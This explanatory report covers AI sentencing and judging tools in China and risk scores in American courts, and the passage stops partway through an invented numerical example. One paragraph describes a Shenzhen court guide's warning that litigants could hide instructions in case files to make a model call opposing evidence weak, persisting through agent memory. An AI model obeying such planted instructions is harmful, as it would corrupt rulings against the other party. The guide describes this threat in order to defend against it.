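1. The prosecutor enters the details of the case. The software considers more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him.
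2. It searches past verdicts and shows the prosecutor similar cases.
3. It suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts his likely sentence.
4. The prosecutor decides what sentence to recommend to the court, and may show the suspect the prediction while negotiating a plea.
5. The judge, who can also consult 206, accepts the recommendation or chooses a different sentence.

Plea negotiations largely settle the sentence in most cases. Under China's plea leniency system, defendants who admit guilt and accept the proposed punishment receive a lighter one, and according to Wu and Lin, 87 per cent of criminal cases end this way. *Plea Leniency and Prosecution Centredness in China's Criminal Process* describes prosecutors as the dominant party because they obtain the guilty plea and the defendant's agreement to a specific sentence. By law, judges should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation.

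In Wu and Lin's example, a prosecutor tells a defendant that the system predicts three to five years, and offers to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now. Whether this is a good offer depends on what the range represents, which the defendant cannot tell from the numbers alone. Since most past defendants pleaded guilty, most past sentences already include a reduction for doing so. If the software does not adjust for this, three to five years is roughly what people receive after pleading guilty, and the defendant may get very little for giving up a trial. If the range instead reflects sentences for people who contested the charge, the offer may be a real discount.

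### What the Shanghai figures measure

Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it. The system also appeared to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent.

These figures cannot by themselves show that the sentences were better. Prosecutors may have used the system more often in simple cases, for example. Suppose judges accept 80 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 per cent in complicated ones, regardless of whether the prosecutor used AI. Suppose also that 86 per cent of the AI-assisted cases were simple, compared with 52 per cent of the others. The acceptance rates would then be:

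- with AI: 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 50% = 75.8%
- without AI: 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 50% = 65.6%

The proportions are invented, but they reproduce the reported rates exactly without the software having any effect. Simple cases also take less time, so the same difference could explain some or all of the 23 per cent. Wu and Lin's *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), the full article behind the summary, lists use, output accuracy and algorithmic transparency among the system's problems. If officials use the system only in some cases, their choice of cases could affect the reported figures.

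Even if prosecutors had used the software in randomly chosen cases, the acceptance rate would measure agreement between prosecutors and judges, both of whom can consult the 206 system. If the system suggests a sentence that is six months too long, the prosecutor may recommend it, and the judge, seeing the same number, may consider it normal. The acceptance rate could therefore rise because both made the same mistake.

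The Shanghai rates are also low by national standards. Xinhua's *More criminal defendants in China shown leniency* (2020) reported that courts adopted 93.47 per cent of the sentences prosecutors proposed in plea cases between January and October 2020. The gap of ten percentage points is hard to interpret because the Shanghai data may cover a different period or a different mix of cases.

A better test would randomly assign cases to prosecutors with and without the software, then have experienced judges review the sentences without knowing which group each case came from. The judges would still disagree about some sentences, but the result could not be due to the choice of cases or a shared prediction.

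### A prediction the defence never sees

In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the system's number first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. This anchoring can happen before the defence has had a chance to argue, so a lawyer may spend the negotiation trying to move a prosecutor away from a number the lawyer does not know about. Fieldwork can show that prosecutors feel this effect but cannot measure it well, and the controlled evidence comes mostly from research on advice to American judges.

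Wu and Lin also worry that officials can avoid responsibility by blaming the system. Hundreds of people helped design 206, so a prosecutor who relied on a wrong number can blame many others, and the defendant is unlikely to find out who was responsible.

They consider the position of the defence the most troubling problem. Defence lawyers cannot use 206 or dispute how its algorithms work, and prosecutors often consult it without their knowledge. The companies that supply the technology treat its workings as trade secrets. Defence lawyers can use other products, such as Fa Xiaotao, which shows how often similar cases succeeded, but these products do not show what the prosecutor typed into 206. If the prosecutor wrongly recorded that the victim had not forgiven the suspect, the suspect's lawyer could spot the mistake by reading the entry, without understanding the algorithm.

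Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before consulting AI, and that the defence should have access to similar tools. Forming an opinion first would work only if judges recorded it, since otherwise nobody could check that they had done so. Access to the tools would help well-resourced lawyers most. Giving the defence a copy of what the prosecutor entered and what the system returned would be cheaper and probably more useful to most defendants.

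### When a judge has to explain disagreeing

Prosecutors and judges can disregard suggestions from 206 or from Xiao Baogong, another Chinese system that suggests sentences. Deviation alerts, by contrast, respond to the judge's own draft.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a platform at the High People's Court of Jiangsu, the province next to Shanghai. The platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence, and calculates how far the actual sentence departs from the prediction. If this "deviance ratio" exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. For example, if the ratio is the difference divided by the prediction, a judge who drafts a sentence of 24 months when the platform predicts 36 has a ratio of 12/36, or 33 per cent. That would trigger a warning at a threshold of 30 per cent but not at 40, so whoever sets the threshold decides how far a judge can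 depart from the prediction without triggering a warning.

The consequences of a warning depend on the court. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which draws on fieldwork and an analysis of court documents, reports that judges must justify deviations to their court's leadership before they can proceed. Some platforms also propose corrections automatically. Judges must also search for similar cases before they rule, and internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar. One provincial high court described the change as a shift from people watching people to an "algorithm-watching-person" system.

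Unlike a prediction that the judge sees at the start, a deviation alert cannot anchor the first draft. Wu and Lin's proposal that judges form their own opinion first has the same advantage. But a judge who keeps the 24 months has to write an explanation and risk displeasing a superior, and can avoid both by changing the sentence to 36 months. A judge who feels strongly that 36 months would be unjust may decide the explanation is worth the trouble, but one who thinks 24 months is only somewhat better may not, and the defendant then serves up to a year longer. This can happen even if no superior ever rejects an explanation. Judges may also learn which sentences trigger warnings and avoid drafting them, and the system will then record fewer deviations and appear to be working well.

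Luo describes a similar effect on legal reasoning, in which judges start with the recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it, instead of starting with the facts. At a court in Jiangsu that uses software to draft whole judgments from templates, judges spoke of "multiple-choice justice" because they had little room to add their own views.

The alerts also fit into an older system of supervision. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that Chinese courts have long worked as hierarchies, in which front-line judges decide routine cases but pass difficult ones up to a presiding judge, then a divisional meeting and finally an adjudication committee. Reforms since 2014 have tried to make judges more responsible for their own cases while letting court leaders intervene in sensitive ones, which software helps them find. Papagianneas studied platforms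 in Jiangxi and Sichuan through official reports, which show how courts want the technology to work, and did not examine how judges use it. Luo's fieldwork comes closer to practice, but measuring how many sentences the alerts changed would require sentencing data from before and after they began.

### The official case for consistency

Chinese officials have good reasons to want alerts. Two people who commit the same fraud should not receive different sentences because they had different judges. A bribed judge should find it hard to hide an unusually light sentence, and court leaders cannot read every judgment themselves.

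Shanghai's court presidents have argued for using AI in the courts for years. Cui Yadong (2017), in *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, presented the technology as a way to modernise the courts. Jia Yu, a later president of the same court, describes continuous quality review and risk warnings as benefits of "digital courts" in *论数字法院* (Jia, 2024), but insists that the judge's primary role must not change. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a dissertation on the Chinese reforms, traces this enthusiasm to a belief that automation can make the administration of justice a real science, and so fairer and more efficient.

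National policy takes the same position. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the courts (*关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*) support software that recommends similar cases and helps draft documents, partly to make judgments more uniform. They also list deviation alerts among the tools for managing courts and keeping them honest. According to China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022), the court also expected AI to relieve judges of minor tasks.

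An alert can show a supervisor that a sentence is unusual, but not why. A bribed judge and a judge who has noticed that the defendant cares for a disabled child may give the same light sentence and trigger the same alert. Supervisors have good reason to ask for an explanation, which could help them tell the two apart. But if past sentences were too harsh across the province, judges who repeat them will trigger no alert and won't have to explain their decisions. Court leaders could partly correct this by also reviewing a random sample of judgments that triggered no alert.

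Defendants would benefit more from consistency if they received the alerts too. A man sentenced to five years when the system predicted three could cite the difference on appeal. Currently, he benefits only if a supervisor decides to act. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue that this reflects a different understanding of transparency. In common law countries, transparency is supposed to let the parties contest a decision, while in China it lets supervisors see the process. They draw a similar contrast over reliability, which common law courts test case by case through argument between the parties, and Chinese courts pursue across the whole system through central oversight.

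The Supreme People's Court's wording supports their reading. Its Opinions require AI systems to be open to review by the "relevant responsible bodies". The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that the Opinions do not specify whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI.

The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender for the second phase of its digital court, says that the project began in 2023 with warnings about flaws in cases and that the court now wants it to help judges handle cases as well. The same court administration would then both advise judges and check their work. A judge could reasonably suspect that ignoring the advice would lead to a warning, even if the two programs were not connected.

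### Shenzhen: the judge decides and the software drafts

Shenzhen, a city of 18 million people next to Hong Kong, built its system around a language model. Eleven judges worked on the project full time, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Liu Zhuang. The courts introduced the system for all civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and later for administrative and criminal ones. It now covers more than 90 per cent of case types, according to Wu Lingshan's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), which cites a white paper published that September.

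| Stage | What the software does | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Helps check the application | Reviews the result |
| Reading the file | Extracts names, dates, sums and evidence, and builds an index | Checks, corrects and adds to it |
| Before the hearing | Summarises the disputed issues and suggests an outline and questions | Decides what to ask |
| After the hearing | Offers material and analysis | Finds the facts, applies the law and reaches a conclusion |
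| Writing the judgment | Drafts reasons for the judge's conclusion | Revises the draft |

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe the core of this process: the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This reverses judgment prediction, because the judge rather than the software supplies the outcome.

The earlier stages can still affect who wins. Suppose a dismissed worker claims compensation for dismissal and unpaid overtime, and submits 400 pages of messages. The software's summary describes the dismissal but omits a few messages about weekend work, and the questions it suggests for the hearing don't cover weekends either. The judge, who has two other hearings that day, doesn't ask about them. The judge makes every finding personally, as the rules require, and rejects the overtime claim for lack of evidence.

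The Shenzhen courts are aware that judges may rely on the system too much. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026) is a guide, written for the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions, to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It warns that judges' core powers could be "hollowed out" if they hand over the examination of evidence or simply order the software to write a judgment. It prohibits "judgment suggestions" and one-click conclusions, and requires a person to confirm every key decision. The guide therefore seems to prohibit the kind of suggested sentence that 206 produces, although courts in both cities follow the same national Opinions.

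The guide also covers a danger that older prediction systems did not have. A litigant could hide an instruction to the model in a scanned document or a recording, such as an instruction to describe the other side's evidence as weak. If the agent has a long-term memory, the instruction might also affect later cases. The guide therefore says that courts should not normally feed raw case documents into an agent, and should clear its memory after each task. This would protect the other side from manipulation, but it also puts another processing step between the worker's messages and the judge.

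The main system has several safeguards, which Wu Lingshan describes:

- It records its own analysis, the points at which the judge made decisions, and related operations.
- Users can trace legal material to its source in an approved database.
- The model runs on a network with no connection to the internet.
- A full-time safety officer can review the system independently and has a veto.

Source tracing should catch a statute that the model invented, but it would not help the worker, because a summary can omit her messages without citing anything false. The log would be more useful to her because it might show whether the judge opened the messages or only read the summary. The safety officer could veto a dangerous feature before it reached a courtroom but, being responsible for the whole system, is unlikely to notice one missing overtime claim.

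When a model drafts the reasons after the judge has decided, the judge may never notice that the argument for the decision does not work. A judge who has to write the reasons may discover the flaw partway through, but a model can produce a well-organised argument for almost any conclusion. Liu Zhuang and other researchers call this an "echo of bias" and expect it to become stronger as models improve at writing reasons. Liu told Yicai that there was not yet enough evidence to confirm it, and considers the overall risk of court AI small compared with the benefits. Liu co-wrote the Shenzhen guide, and so knows the system well but is not a fully independent evaluator of it.

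Judges who handle small loan disputes told Liu that they had little use for the drafting tool because their cases needed no complicated reasoning. One judge thought it was also of limited help in the hardest cases. Others, including judges who hear complex company disputes, used it often. One senior judge valued it because it did not omit details.

### What fewer appeals and reversals can show

By the end of August 2026, the Shenzhen system had helped judges read the files in 609,000 cases and draft 678,000 documents. The white paper's figures for 2025, as Wu Lingshan reports them, suggest that the courts' performance improved markedly.

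| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases closed in 2025 | 773,828 |
| Cases closed per judge | 744, up by 249 |
| Monthly closures per judge | Up 60% since before the system |
| Appeal rate | Down 48% |
| Rate at which higher judges changed a judgment or sent it back | Down 65% |

*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) adds that Shenzhen's judges each handled 261 more cases than the average for Guangdong, the surrounding province. But according to the white paper, technology was not the only cause. The courts also changed how they managed trials, developed specialised procedures and gave staff more motivation.

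The number of cases resolved per judge can also rise because fewer judges share the work. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported that Shenzhen's courts resolved 31 per cent more civil and commercial cases in the three months after the launch, while the number per judge rose by 48.5 per cent, from 33 to 49 a month. If both percentages cover the same cases and periods, the number of judges in the calculation fell by about 12 per cent (1.31 / 1.485 ≈ 0.88). The courts may have moved some judges elsewhere because the system saved time, or for other reasons, leaving their colleagues with more work.

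The 65 per cent fall in the reversal rate is harder to interpret, because the rate could be a share of all judgments or of appeals. Suppose that before the system, parties appealed 100 of every 1,000 judgments and higher judges overturned 10. A 48 per cent fall in appeals leaves 52. If the reversal rate is a share of all judgments, 3.5 reversals remain, and 6.7 per cent of appeals succeed, down from 10 per cent. If it is a share of appeals, only 3.5 per cent of appeals succeed, which is about 1.8 reversals per 1,000 judgments. In either case, an appeal is less likely to succeed than before.

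Appeal and reversal rates would fall if judges missed fewer facts and explained their decisions more clearly, because fewer people would have reason to appeal and higher courts would find less to correct. A larger share of routine loan cases would also lower both rates. Fluent writing could have the same effect, because a worker who receives ten pages of well-written reasons may conclude that an appeal is hopeless, even if the judgment is wrong.

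Appeal judges may also overlook what the trial judge overlooked. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court reviews judgments from the city's district courts, and both levels use the system. If an appeal judge relies on a summary from the same software, the summary may leave out the same messages about weekend work. Luo claims more broadly that appeals are becoming less meaningful because decisions already carry the authority of the algorithm. The Shenzhen figures are compatible with that claim but do not confirm it.

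The courts introduced the system for civil cases first, so they could use existing data to compare changes in civil reversals with changes in criminal and administrative ones during the months when only civil judges had it. The effects of reforms that applied equally to all judges would largely cancel out. The courts could also ask judges from another city to review a random sample of judgments, including ones that nobody appealed, using the original files and no AI summary.

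### "For reference only" at 744 cases a year

Under the Supreme People's Court's 2022 Opinions, which both cities cite or follow, AI may not replace a judge's decision, however advanced it becomes. Its results may serve only as a reference for trial work or trial supervision, and the person who decides the case bears final responsibility. Users may decline AI assistance and may stop using it at any time.

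Whether judges can treat the system's output as a mere reference depends partly on how much time they have. A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year and handles 744 cases has an average of 2 hours and 41 minutes for each. A year earlier, with 495 cases, the average was just over 4 hours. These averages include very simple cases, and assistants do some of the work. Even so, the system and the other reforms must save judges about 80 minutes of routine work per case if judges are to spend as long as before on listening and deciding.

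The white paper gives examples of file reading that once took a day and now takes less than an hour, which saves the judge far more than 80 minutes. In a small loan dispute, the judge may not have had 80 minutes of work to save. The white paper expresses the hope that AI will free judges to listen and explain, but the caseload figures suggest that much of the saved time has gone into closing more cases. The pressure extends beyond Shenzhen. The Supreme People's Court's work report (2026) put the number of cases before Chinese courts in 2025 at 37.5 million, 10.8 per cent more than the year before.

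The logs could show whether judges really check the output. The rule is probably working if judges substantially revise most drafts and often go back to the original evidence. If they approve most drafts within minutes and change only a few words, the court is adopting the software's account of the case despite the rule. Publishing these figures would reveal nothing about individual litigants and would give better evidence of human control than the number of cases closed.

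The right to decline assistance also protects judges less when supervisors use the same technology. A judge can close the drafting tool but cannot opt out of a deviation alert that goes to the court's leadership. The Opinions permit such alerts by allowing AI results to serve as a reference for supervision as well as for trial work. An output can therefore affect a judge's standing at work even when the judge is free not to use it.

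Holding judges responsible may even encourage them to follow the predictions. Yicai notes that Chinese judges bear lifelong responsibility for the quality of their cases. If a judge gives 24 months despite a prediction of 36 and the defendant later commits a serious crime, the record will show that the judge departed from the prediction. A judge who wants to avoid blame will therefore give 36 months, because even if 24 was right, the judge can say that the sentence matched similar cases.

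The rule gives a defendant an identifiable person to hold responsible, which is more than the vendors of most prediction tools offer. But that person is the judge, who has the least control over the software. Court leaders and developers set the alert threshold, chose the training data and decided how many cases each judge should handle. The Opinions mention procedures for investigating responsibility but don't explain when either group would have to answer for a bad result.

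Enforcement is also uncertain. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes the Opinions as a policy guideline rather than an enforceable regulation, although judges who misuse AI could face sanctions under the general law on judges, in proceedings inside the court system. The worker who lost her overtime claim could appeal on the ground that the judge ignored her messages, but the record that might prove this is in the court's log, which the Opinions give her no right to see.

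## Risk scores before American judges

American researchers have compared similar cases decided with and without risk scores. The published figures from Shanghai and Shenzhen include no such comparison for those cities' systems, so they do not show how much a system's output influences a judge's decision.

A risk score predicts a defendant's conduct rather than a court's decision, so this evidence applies only partly to legal judgment prediction. A judge who reads "high risk" still has to decide how many months to impose. A predicted sentence of 36 months would be easier to copy because it is already in months.

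Most of the tools are simple. According to *Man and machine*, the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, nearly all use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges see before trial, combines nine weighted factors.

Researchers often rate such tools by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In one review of six pretrial tools, the values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, the score ranks about one such pair in four wrongly.

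### State v. Loomis

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included bar charts from COMPAS, a commercial program, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

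Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the use of the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He objected, first, that he could not test whether his score was accurate, because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. Second, he argued that the score described how a group of similar people had behaved, although he had a right to a sentence based on his own case. Third, he objected that the program took his sex into account.

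The court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information about himself, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. It also noted that the score was only one factor, and that the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without it. Finally, it held that including his sex made the predictions more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates. Research supports the last point, since tools that treat women like men can overestimate women's risk.

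The answer about secrecy is weaker. Loomis could correct the questionnaire if it listed an arrest that never happened, but he could not find out whether the formula gave too much weight to being unemployed, let alone argue that it did. The Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age?* quotes researchers who call an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face".

The sentencing judge's assurance that the score made no difference is also hard to rely on, because the score may have anchored the judge without the judge noticing.

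The court did limit how judges could use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. A sentencing report that includes the scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups rather than a particular high-risk person;
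- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and no study had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The last warning matches the account in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which says that Northpointe developed COMPAS in the late 1990s to plan and manage offenders' cases.

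A defence lawyer can quote these warnings, but they do not make an individual score contestable. The judge learns from them that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much for this defendant. A judge who wanted to correct for possible racial bias would have to guess the size of the correction. Unlike many defendants in Shanghai, Loomis knew that an output existed, and he could examine what went into it, but he could dispute the result only in general terms.

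### An open formula and an unreviewable judge

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, so that low-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternatives to prison. The article *Assessing Risk* notes that Virginia publishes its instrument and does not use proprietary software. A lawyer there can therefore recalculate a client's score by hand.

*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) discusses *Brooks v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 Virginia case in which the sentencing guidelines recommended a longer sentence for Brooks once his risk score was included. The law allowed anything from two to ten years, and the trial judge preferred the longer recommendation. Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld the sentence because the judge was free to follow the guidelines or ignore them. It did not ask how much the judge had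 relied on the score.

The judge's freedom to disregard the score was a reason to allow it in Loomis's case and a reason not to examine its effect in Brooks's case. Together, the two rulings would allow a score into the courtroom and then shield it from review.

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* now requires the judicial officer to make all decisions on detention and sentencing. That requirement would not have changed anything for Brooks, because a judge made the decision in that case.

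### Two meanings of a fair score

The warning about minority offenders reflects a dispute that began two months before the Loomis ruling. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

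Both statements can be true. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups. In group A, 60 will be arrested again, and in group B, 20 will. In each group, the tool labels three quarters of the people who will be arrested again as high risk, and three quarters of the people it labels high risk are arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be arrested again | 60 | 20 |
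| Correctly labelled high risk | 45 | 15 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 15 | 5 |
| People who will not be arrested again | 40 | 80 |
| Share of those people wrongly labelled | 37.5% | 6.25% |

A "high risk" label is equally accurate in both groups, but people in group A who would not have been arrested are six times as likely to get it as their counterparts in group B. *Man and machine* explains that no imperfect tool can equalize both the label's accuracy and this error rate when the groups have different arrest rates. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness the tool should have, and a defendant can reasonably ask who chose and why.

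The arrest rates may be misleading. The tools predict arrests or convictions, and if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look riskier even if they commit no more crime. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because a court records them the same way for everyone.

### Virginia: advice that judges followed unevenly

Fairness also depends on what judges do with a score. Yi-Jen Ho, a professor of information systems, and two colleagues studied this in Virginia, where the instrument recommends alternatives such as probation for offenders with low scores. An early version of the study covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions (Tulane University, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, 2024). The later work examined more than 32,000 non-violent drug felonies over 11 years, according to Schmitt (*Leading information systems scholar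 Ho joins Harbert faculty*, 2026).

In the early version, a recommendation made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. Judges gave men and women comparable sentences when they had recommendations, but sentenced men more harshly when they did not.

Judges treated Black and white defendants about equally on the basis of the scores alone, but they refused Black defendants probation more often when the tool recommended it. Black offenders received alternatives to jail about 6 per cent less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average.

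In its headline, the university said that racial bias "persisted", but these details suggest that some of the gap arose from how judges responded to the advice. Uneven leniency can create a gap even when everybody benefits. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black and white defendants, and their sentences start out equal. If the advice shortens white defendants' sentences by 1.5 months and Black defendants' by half a month, the average falls by one month, which would look like a success if reported alone, but Black defendants' sentences are now one month longer than white defendants'.

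Ho also concluded that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. About 14 per cent of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative to jail, compared with 25.71 per cent when the judge jailed the offender instead. Kasavaraju's *Sentencing Fairness and Crime Prediction* cites the 2023 working paper but gives 14.11 and 17.32 per cent, a gap of about 3 percentage points rather than 12, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

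The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Jail may make people more likely to reoffend, for example by making them lose a job. But judges may also have jailed the people who worried them most, such as a defendant who had threatened a witness, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever their sentence. Comparing released defendants with jailed ones cannot separate these explanations. A more convincing comparison would use defendants whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for a recommendation, since they should otherwise be much alike.

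Ho suggests that judges should pause and reconsider when they depart from the advice. This resembles the deviation alerts in Jiangsu, but Virginia could limit the pause to cases in which a judge refuses a recommended alternative to jail. The pause would then encourage only leniency, and it would apply to the decisions in which the racial gap appeared.

### Earlier findings from Virginia

An earlier evaluation of the same state was less favourable. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but detected no overall gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In the first version, published in 2019, defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, and the judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

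The two studies can be reconciled because Ho measured how a recommendation affected people with low scores, while Stevenson and Doleac evaluated the whole policy. If, for example, 500 low scorers each serve a month less and 500 high scorers each serve a month more, the low scorers benefit but the state's prisons stay as full as before.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges systematically departed from the advice by being lenient towards young people, who get higher scores from the instrument because they reoffend more often. This looks like an error only if the sole aim is to prevent crime. A judge may think a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, and blame is a legitimate part of sentencing. In simulations, following the instrument strictly would have reduced incarceration, but it would also have slightly increased reoffending and led to relatively longer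 sentences for the young.

Judges also departed from the advice in a way that is harder to defend, by giving Black defendants longer sentences than it implied. The same discretion protected young defendants from a crude formula, so a rule requiring judges to follow the score would have removed that protection along with these racial differences.

Some judges barely use risk scores. Early in the pandemic, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to consult a new sentencing tool. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and court officials there and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, mostly for organisational reasons rather than distrust of technology. Whether a judge considers a defendant's score can therefore depend on courthouse routines unrelated to the case.

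### Kentucky: cover for a lenient decision

A risk score such as "moderate risk" is a prediction, while a recommendation such as "release without money bail" is advice on what the judge should do. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effects of the two by studying a period when bail judges in Kentucky received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent.

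Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changes how a mistake affects the judge. If a judge releases a man who then robs a shop, the newspapers may blame the judge, but the judge can point to the official tool if it recommended release. The recommendation would have this effect even if the judge learned nothing new about the man.

Chinese judges, who bear lifelong responsibility for their cases, can likewise point to a predicted sentence to defend a decision. The effect depends on what the tool recommends. Kentucky's lenient recommendations made it less risky for judges to release defendants, but a tool that usually recommended detention could make it riskier.

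*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. A judge might, for example, cite one defendant's high score as the reason for a curfew but never mention another defendant's low score.

Kentucky's judges also varied in their response to risk scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes an earlier study by Stevenson of House Bill 463, the state's bail reform. Before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than those in cities and suburbs. The gap shrank and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more strongly. A single statewide tool can therefore change which defendants are worse off because some courts respond to it more strongly than others.

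RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, with no difference in reoffending. Judges who departed from the recommendations often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. The researchers could not explain half of the variation between judges by anything they observed about them. If the judges had similar cases, the result suggests that stricter judges detained many people without making anyone safer.

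### The randomised trial in Dane County

All these studies have to account for differences between cases, judges or periods. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the score by chance. The first such trial in an American courtroom tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin.

The judge received the PSA's scores and bail recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Because a case number has nothing to do with what a person did, any consistent difference between the even- and odd-numbered cases should come from the PSA.

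In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported preliminary results showing that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated as risky, which would have widened an existing difference between the sexes. It had no substantial effect on racial differences. Ho's Virginia study found the reverse for both sex and race, so neither study supports a general rule about how risk scores affect fairness.

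*Man and machine* summarises later analyses, which also found no improvement. Across 1,891 cases, judges released people who went on to reoffend, and imposed harsher conditions on people who would not have, at about the same rates with the PSA as without it. This held across sex and race, and the earlier hints about women did not amount to a clear effect on these errors.

The judge followed the PSA's recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, which sounds like considerable influence but need not be. If a judge would have made the recommended decision anyway in a share *a* of cases, and gives way in a share *J* of the rest, then

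agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *J*

If *a* = 0.7, the judge agrees with the recommendation 70 per cent of the time even when *J* is zero and the PSA changes nothing. If *a* = 0.6, the same 70 per cent means that the judge followed the recommendation in a quarter of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed. The agreement rate therefore has to be compared with how often the judge unknowingly matched the recommendation in the odd-numbered cases.

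A null result also has limits. About 30 per cent of the people in the trial had one of the main bad outcomes. If the cases split evenly, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(0.3 × 0.7 × 2 / 945) ≈ 0.021

A trial can usually detect a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 6 percentage points. The PSA was therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a change of two points. In a county that handles 10,000 arrests, two points would be 200 people.

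A 2025 analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues suggests that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have produced more mistakes than the judge made alone, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it. Imai and colleagues had also warned that the recommendations might be too severe unless a county considered missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. The judge did not follow the PSA in three cases out of ten, which may have protected some defendants.

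### How a trial can misjudge full use

The Dane County analysis assumes that showing the judge a score in one case has no effect on the judge's decision in the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is doubtful, especially because only one judge took part. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who has no score in half of all cases may stick to a familiar routine and ignore the score in the other half. The judge might also learn from the scored cases what the tool rates as risky and apply that to the unscored ones, which would make the two groups look alike even though the tool had influenced both.

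Raji and Liu describe the judge's "responsiveness", the probability *J* of giving way when the score and the judge disagree, as something that changes with experience. They set out three versions of the model. In one, responsiveness rises with the share of cases in which the judge sees a score:

*J* = baseline + *f*(share of past cases with a score)

In another, judges can act on only a limited number of warnings, so they respond less as they see more "high risk" labels. For example, a court with few jail places cannot detain everyone the tool flags. In the third, judges learn how the cases turned out and trust the tool less after each error.

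To illustrate with invented numbers how much this could matter, suppose the judge and the tool disagree in 20 cases out of 100, the tool labels 40 per cent of defendants high risk, and 30 per cent of its predictions are wrong. In a trial of the tool, the judge sees its scores in half of the cases, and the court then adopts it for all of them.

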